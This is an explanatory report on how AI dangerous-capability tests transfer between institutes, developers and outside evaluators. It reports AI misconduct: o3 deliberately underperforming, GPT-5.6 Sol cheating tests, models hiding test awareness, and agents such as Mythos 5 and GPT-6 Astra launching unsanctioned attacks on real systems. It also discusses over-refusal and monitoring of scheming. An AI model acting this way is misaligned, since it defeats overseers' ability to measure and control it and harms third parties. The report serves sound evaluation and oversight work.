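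The exercise is more informative about grading. A language model first judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people from the institutes graded the same answers. The model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that the model accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful information.

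The Japanese team published the full counts for 400 answers from each of the two models. For one model, human graders rejected 81 answers, and the judge rejected 41 of those and no others. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, and one who used human graders about 20%. For the other model, the judge rejected 11 of the 30 answers that human graders rejected. The graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, so the true disagreement may be larger.

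Human graders also disagreed with each other. When prompted about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the model gave similar answers in English and French, but the English grader thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it was detailed enough. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, so differences between graders could account for up to a fifth. Graders of a biology test must also judge how much detail makes instructions usable, and they would need laboratory experience to do so.

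Local law and language changed some of the questions too. A Canadian team found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright has expired. The English prompts included a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. A regulator that translates a developer's test therefore also changes it to some extent.

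In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore gave two models tasks involving fraud or private data, along with simulated tools such as email and payment systems (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two other models judged the results. Averaged over all languages, these judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

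Agents are harder to grade because graders have to assess a whole series of actions. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed them for having started, while some of the judges passed them because they hadn't finished. The organisers had also removed the judges' verdicts from the graders' worksheets since February, so part of the rise in disagreement may come from more independent grading.

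Even the English baseline differed slightly between teams. In the same report, the Canadian team gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%.

### Cyber tests in three institutes

The cybersecurity part of the July 2025 exercise is the closest the network has come to testing whether evaluation standards for a dangerous capability transfer between testers. Britain's institute, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same tests on two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran some of these tests, so a regulator and a research institute used the same materials.

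Both sets of tasks are in the capture-the-flag format. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and the testers used a version prepared by the American centre. Intercode's 79 tasks turned out to be much easier. The testers shared the Inspect software, and the British staff proposed code to convert each model's messages and tool calls into the form Inspect requires.

They agreed on a baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. The model had ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line and a tool for running Python programs. The testers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings and left the others alone. (The tests of different prompts used a temperature of 1.0, with their own baseline.)

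| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% of its value; Model F's changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompts with more guidance on reasoning | Up to about six points lower on Intercode, and little change on Cybench |
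| Removal of the command line or the Python tool | Slightly lower scores and far more tokens |

The testers used one statistical model to estimate all these effects, accounting for differences in task difficulty. The choice of tasks mattered most. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The effects of prompts and tools were too small to distinguish from chance.

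These results suggest that a small difference in settings need not ruin a comparison. They also suggest that a developer and a regulator who each choose their own cyber test will get results that differ much more than those of two testers who share one. But both models were fairly weak on the harder tasks, and the confidence intervals were wide. A more capable model might gain a lot from a setting that made no difference to these two.

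The analysis can't show how much the three testers differed. The statistical model has terms for the AI model, temperature, tokens, tools and prompts, but none for the institute that ran the test. The text of the report doesn't give a separate baseline score for each institute. Without either, nobody can calculate the between-laboratory variance that ISO's method requires.

Because the institutes divided the work, a difference between them could look like an effect of temperature or prompts, for example if one institute ran all the temperature tests and another ran all the prompt tests. Most of the measured effects were small, so the institutes' results probably didn't differ much, although two differences could have cancelled out. Comparing a baseline average from each of the three institutes would have shown more directly how much they differed.

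Model E became less successful at high temperatures and Model F did not, but the two also differed in other settings that affect randomness. At each step, Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens, and only among those that together made up 95% of the probability, while Model E had no such limits. Anyone repeating the test would need to copy these limits as well as the temperature.

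The rule for counting attempts matters even more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts. If it succeeded half the time on those 45, it must have solved about 22 other tasks every time to reach an average of about 56%. A tester who reports the average success rate would publish 56%, while one who counts a task as solved after any success in ten attempts would publish about 85% from the same logs.

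The test environment caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not reach a website to download a file, although staff could open the file in an ordinary browser.

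The wrong file name affects every tester who uses the shared task files, but internet access varies by organisation because each has its own security rules. An institute that lets agents reach the internet might get a higher score than one that isolates them, even if both follow the written procedure.

The report also misstates one of its own results. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues find that Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F was largely unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's shorter account repeats the error, so anyone who reads only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

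The cyber tests of February 2025 add little on this point because only one institute, Britain's, ran them. It ran both tests, with ten attempts per task, after the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had agreed on a common set-up. The Network reports that agreeing beforehand saved time in the analysis.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on some of the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them. OpenAI checked whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against their users. Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine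 oversight.

Most of this testing measured how models tend to behave, whereas dangerous-capability tests measure the most a model can do. Anthropic's test of covert sabotage came closest to a capability test.

The meaning of a refusal depends on what is being tested. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of whether models invent facts. Declining can be the right behaviour in those tests, since a model shouldn't make up an answer it doesn't know. In a test of biological knowledge, the same refusals would make the model look less capable than it is, and testers would need to get around them.

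The exchange is also weaker evidence about transfer between testers than it first appears, because each company ran tests it had written itself on the other's models. To test transfer, Anthropic would have had to run OpenAI's tests on a model that OpenAI had already tested, so that the two companies could compare scores. The exchange did show that competitors can give each other enough access for such a comparison.

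### When the scoring rule decides the result

One organisation can get very different results from the same model by changing how it scores the runs. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, which means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work.

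Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 30 and cheats in the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the testers exclude the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. METR's cut-off is a 50% success rate, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

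METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times its lowest. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are best read as longer than it can measure. Even so, a regulator with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would reach opposite conclusions depending on a rule that a short report might not mention.

None of these scoring rules is right for every purpose. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can do a week of useful programming, a run in which it tricked the scorer should not count as a success. In a hacking test, finding an unplanned way to the flag may be the skill that testers are worried about. Testers should therefore base the scoring rule on the threat model and set it before they see the results.

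The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation published both scores on the same day.

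The ARC-AGI-3 results show that changing the software around a recent model can raise its score from one with plenty of room for improvement to a nearly perfect one. The test measures general ability, though, so the results are not direct evidence about weapons or cyberattacks, and biology or cyber tests may be more or less sensitive to that software. The results also don't show how far two independent testers would differ, because one organisation ran both versions and knew exactly what it had changed.

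The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies. A dangerous-capability evaluation, however, usually aims to find the most that someone could get out of a model, so the higher score is the relevant one if an attacker could use the same features. A tester that uses only one neutral harness for every company's models may therefore underestimate what all of them can do, and by different amounts.

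This seems to conflict with the July 2025 cyber tests, where removing a tool made little difference. Those models may have been able to work around the loss easily, for instance by running Python from the command line. Managing memory over a long task is harder to replace. Those models were also more than a year older, and a model that gives up early gets little benefit from better memory.

### From test scores to the laboratory

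Even if every tester gets the same score, the score may not predict what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues tested this for biology in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks that together represented the main steps of producing a virus. They randomly chose who could use AI models from mid-2025 and who had only the internet.

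About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is roughly four people compared with five, so the difference means very little. People with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, though this difference was not quite statistically significant either.

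Models of that period already did very well on written questions about virology. A tester who predicted from those scores that novices with a model would succeed in this laboratory trial would have been wrong, probably because the questions test knowledge, while laboratory work also takes manual skill, patience and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. A novice may also fail to ask the model the right question or to recognise a bad answer.

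The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. An increase of six points would nearly double the success rate, which a regulator might well consider serious. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at giving guidance or understanding photographs of an experiment.

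The trial matters for transfer because it checks whether the written tests measure the capability they are meant to measure. Repeating it with current models would be useful for another group to do, but a laboratory study with 150 people takes months, and developers will have released newer models by then. Outside testers will probably have to keep relying on written tests for most decisions and use occasional trials to correct how they interpret the scores.

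### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a chemical sample, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that suggest this ability is already strong. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

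Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves, which it may. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test and left a note in its files about a plan to delete high-scoring models. O'Brien reports that the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. Because the note made the situation artificial, the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often it does so in ordinary tests.

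Two testers can get different scores because one's test looks more artificial than the other's. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks when it takes them for real work and 20% when it recognises them as a test. Tester A uses obviously fake company names and empty folders, and the model recognises the test 80% of the time. Tester B uses realistic files, and the model recognises the test 20% of the time. On average, A will measure 28% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%) and B will measure 52% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), even though both used the same tasks, prompts and token limit, and neither made a mistake that would show up in the code.

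Small differences between testers could have this effect. One tester may use a published task that the model saw in training, or mention in the instructions that the exercise is an evaluation. Even the format of the flag can show that the task is a test. If both testers use the same recognisable materials, each will measure 28%, and comparing their results won't reveal any problem.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the July 2025 tests of fraud, an agent created a false identity and used it in a simulated application for a Social Security number, while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. Seah and colleagues found at least two English runs of one model and five of the other in which the agent seemed aware it was in a simulation. A model that believes it is in a simulation may carry out a request it would refuse in actual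 use. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

Testers can't simply exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model that recognises a test usually doesn't mention it. A better check is to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. If the scores match, awareness probably makes little difference for that task, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests. O'Brien recommends that developers keep their models' reasoning readable and give outside testers access to the models' internal workings, so that testers can look for awareness that doesn't show in the answers.

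Testers can also disagree because they have unequal access to the model. A developer that can read the model's full reasoning might notice that it worked out the right answer and withheld it, while an outside tester that sees only the final answer would record that the model couldn't solve the problem.

### Which kinds of transfer these designs can test

The joint exercises are a good check on whether different testers can run the same evaluation. Several institutes with different staff and computers got the same tests to work, and in the cyber part of July 2025 one of them was a regulator. But the institutes used published tasks and mostly open models, met regularly and helped each other with the code. An institute that receives a developer's secret test and a few pages of instructions would have a harder time.

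The November 2024 design is the best test of reproduction because each institute published its own score for the same model and questions. The cyber exercise could have done the same if the three baselines had been reported separately. In a stronger version, each tester would elicit the model's capabilities independently and submit its score before seeing anyone else's. The testers would then compare logs, so that readers could see how much the independent scores differ and how much discussion narrows the gap.

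Testing interpretation requires different people to judge the same evidence. The multilingual exercise did this for single answers, and its French and English graders disagreed about how much detail is harmful. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would suit a larger study in which staff from developers, institutes and regulators each assess danger from the same logs. The biology trial and pairs of realistic and artificial tasks can show whether an interpretation is correct, even when everyone agrees on it.

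None of these designs can test whether an institution will accept a result from somebody else's test. The members of the network chose their tests together, and no release, fine or safeguard depended on the scores. Acceptance is tested only when an institution has to act on such a result, especially one it did not want.

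## Outside tests of unreleased models

When a government institute or a non-profit tests a model before release, the developer can still change its plans, so these tests come closer than the joint exercises to showing whether a company accepts an outsider's result. However, each test covers a single model, on terms that the two sides agreed privately. It can show in detail how one company responded, but it is little help in judging how common that response is.

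In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which outside testers rerun the developer's tests or check its methods and reasoning, from robustness work, in which they use their own methods. Some outsiders instead supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Only a rerun directly shows whether a developer's evaluation standard works when others apply it. The Forum acknowledges that reruns are hard to arrange, and the best-known published outside tests are of other kinds.

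The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. AISI published their joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes used their own tests rather than reproducing the companies' results. Both models were already on sale when the reports appeared, and readers could not tell whether the findings had influenced either release.

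### Claude Mythos Preview and a simulated company network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered the model too powerful for general release, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The model did so well on Anthropic's own cyber tests that Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the results could be "approximated with 'yes'" (*Claude Mythos*).

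AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK institute tested the model before deployment with tasks it had built itself. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

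Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the institute expected that a larger budget would have raised the scores. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would attack the equipment itself.

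The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute drew no stronger conclusion because the test ranges have no defenders, lack some common security tools and do not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

The institute and Anthropic therefore agreed that the model was unusually capable, but they used different tests, so nobody learned whether Anthropic's tests would give the same scores if the institute ran them. The institute's account mentions no change in Anthropic's plans, but the company was already holding the model back, so a finding of strong cyber skills gave it no reason to change them. A harder test of whether developers accept the institute's findings would be a case in which a developer planned a wide release and the institute found a serious danger.

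In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Randomly distributing the two Mythos versions' nine successes among their twenty attempts would give the newer version six or more about 18% of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the change from three successes to six.

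The newer checkpoint also makes reports harder to compare. A developer and an institute can both publish results for "Mythos Preview" but mean versions with different abilities. The institute notes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

The institute's separate work on tracking progress over time shows how hard it is to compare models consistently while also eliciting their full capabilities. It gives every model the same simple harness and only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what models can do. Mythos Preview still completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and without the token limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. A regulator that adopted this suite could fairly compare older models but would learn little about the limits of the newest ones.

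### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning without running new tests. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report under review, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. For many claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it did not think its methods would work if a developer tried to game the review.

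METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they could have missed more.

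The most detailed case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

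The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer that the sixteen employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Most people would consider a 30% chance far too high to ignore, but if all sixteen had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the company could have reported that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold.

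Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, and later wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw a risk of bias in following up only the answers that implied danger, though it had no evidence that the company had pressured anyone. METR also learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR (2026) calls this a significant issue in its May summary of the original review.

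METR also questioned the threshold itself. If models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not rule out that danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it also had its own test results and knew that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a relevant science. An outside body can therefore accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting the standard of evidence behind it, so METR's agreement does not show that Anthropic's standard transferred.

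The review changed what Anthropic planned to publish more than what it did with the model. METR expected the company to correct its summary of the survey and prepared an updated review on that assumption. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR started work on 6 March. In the sabotage review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents, which is evidence that an evaluator deciding before release would not have.

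### Who confirms that a model has crossed a threshold

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its level for models that can attack many well-protected systems on their own. AISI published its only relevant test on 28 September. In simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, without being asked to. It completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off.

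The test supports OpenAI's view that Astra has serious offensive skills, but it doesn't confirm the Critical designation. It mainly measured how often the model attacks without permission, while the threshold concerns what the model can do when someone wants it to attack. A model might be able to break into a well-protected system but never do so unprompted. The simulated targets might also be easier to attack than the systems in OpenAI's definition.

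Anthropic's weapons evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, is harder to check. In the exercise with expert teams, the graders' estimate was lower for Opus 5.5 than for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic still placed below its threshold for novel weapons. That estimate alone would presumably not have put Opus 5.5 over the threshold. The institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no chemical or biological evaluation of Opus 5.5. Government experts may well have done one in secret, but the public can't use an unpublished result to confirm Anthropic's evaluation.

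Outside confirmation matters more for Anthropic's finding than for OpenAI's. A company that finds its model below a threshold avoids costly safeguards, so outsiders have more reason to suspect that it has understated the risk. They have less reason to suspect exaggeration when a company rates its own model Critical and takes on those safeguards, although the label also advertises a powerful product.

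Outside testers can also confirm that a model has an ability more easily than they can confirm that it lacks one. If they can reproduce a single attack on a well-protected system, they have proved that the attack is possible. To confirm that a model can't give experts much help with a new weapon, they have to consider better prompts, better tools and more skilled users, and after each failed attempt, someone else might still have succeeded. Negative findings, on which ordinary releases depend, therefore require the deepest access and the most time.

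### What kind of access testers need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

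| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Testers send prompts and read the answers. They also get the model's written reasoning, a version without training to refuse, and control over the safety filters | Testers can train the model on their own data, change how it chooses words and see the probability of each word | Testers can see and change the model's internal activity, and train it in ways they design |
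| Information | The system prompt, the dangerous topics in the training data, details of the safeguards and brief statements about internal test results | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods and settings | Full internal reports and transcripts, the contents of the training data and the design of the harness |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
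| Suitable for | Small updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

The probabilities in Access Level 2 reduce random error in test results. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability 0.3. A tester who can see only the answers has to ask many times, and after 100 attempts the estimate still has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. A tester who can see the probabilities can read the 0.3 immediately. The probabilities help much less with a long cyberattack, which involves thousands of choices and the responses of other computers.

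A model may have learned to refuse certain requests or underperform on them, and some extra training on new data can bring out the hidden ability. Testers with access to the model's internal activity can also look for signs that it is performing below its true level. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside testers had not yet tried this deepest kind of access on models whose weights are secret.

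Reproducing a developer's result requires at least the detailed methods in Access Level 2 of the table, and for an agent test it probably also requires the harness design in Access Level 3. At Access Level 1, the developer only has to make brief statements about its own tests. METR once received even less detail, when OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results.

Charnock and colleagues think the three access levels match three expressions in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they worked from public information, which may lag behind what companies do privately. They consider Access Level 2 achievable for the leading developers.

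AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that testers have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under test. It recommends also giving them, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. It also recommends letting testers retrain a model if customers will be able to do so. Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies which kind of access is necessary in which case, so testers and developers still have a lot to negotiate.

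### Days instead of weeks

Testers often get far less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Apollo Research and the UK institute, had a week or less. In the summer of 2026, some testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. Several organisations often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

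Under such a cap, a single set of attempts can take up the whole testing period, leaving the tester no time to fix a fault and start again. Ten attempts at the institute's 32-step range, at up to 100 million tokens each, may need a billion tokens. At a hypothetical cap of 100,000 tokens a minute, that would take 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days of continuous running.

Lack of time affects elicitation most. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that its middle tier of testing, which includes tailored elicitation and some expert probing, takes one to two weeks. A tester with five days mostly has to reuse existing tasks and prompts, which may suit older models better. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so short access biases results towards the conclusion that a model is safe, which also allows the developer to release it on schedule.

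A longer period also has a drawback. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a test that starts 20 business days earlier may cover a version that never reaches the public. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that differences between versions can matter. One solution would be to do the slow work on an early version and repeat a short set of tests on the final one.

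Testers are short of time partly because they depend on companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". A company may not invite back a tester who demands another month. Some tests have also become very expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cyber benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments.

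### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways in which it could go wrong:

- Testers who see word probabilities can work out some of the model's size and structure, and access to its internal activity might help someone reconstruct parts of the model.
- A tester's notes on how to get past the safeguards would help criminals if they leaked.
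- A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a real attack.
- Testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

The last of these is the unwritten knowledge that laser builders passed on during visits. Visits that help outsiders learn to run a test can also spread a company's secrets, so a developer can't fully encourage the sharing of tests while preventing leaks.

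Charnock and colleagues propose remedies that other industries already use. The model can stay on the developer's servers while testers work through a controlled interface. Accounts can expire automatically, limit each person to the access the job requires, and log every action. Testers who have passed background checks and signed a confidentiality agreement can read the most sensitive documents in a room at the company. Newer methods, such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even from its operator), could reduce the need for trust, but they are still inconvenient and don't work well for very large computations.

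These measures seem adequate against most leaks, since banks and drug companies let inspectors see valuable secrets under similar rules. They do much less to address the newer danger of a model escaping the test. AISI has disclosed an incident in its own cyber testing in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Earlier that year, an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

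Developers' own tests have gone wrong in the same way, so this doesn't justify leaving all testing to them. But outside testers need secure computers as well as expertise. On 1 October, the institute described changes to its test environment and said that some of the work remained. Working on the developer's premises may be the only option a small non-profit can afford, though it makes the tester more dependent on the company.

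### Levels of assurance

The access levels describe what testers receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence a finding deserves. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit would also compare the developer's practices with relevant standards and cover models that the developer uses only internally.

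The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all leading developers. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

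METR's reviews resemble AAL-1 on this scale. METR saw confidential material and found a real error, but it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. A reader can learn a lot from such a review if they believe Anthropic is honest but might reason badly, and much less if they suspect the company hides results, however careful METR was.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's findings expire when the model or its safeguards change significantly. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An official body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures would probably increase trust, but a company could still pass an audit against a weak capability threshold.

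### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The main argument for doing so, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which no test just before release could have prevented.

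The first arrangements cover these subjects:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
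| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest training run by trial and error; a possible further test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

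Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun, and named the biology specialists SecureBio as another evaluator. A Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says that six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. This is a clear improvement on the earlier review, in which Anthropic had a general veto but didn't use it.

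Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the staff who run the joint business have a reason to please Anthropic.

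OpenAI described its four arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

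The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on documents. Collins's laser builders also picked up unwritten details through conversation. An employee may likewise mention in passing that a test always fails on one kind of task, or that the team changed the scoring after the first run. Communication with outside evaluators was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on confidential information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

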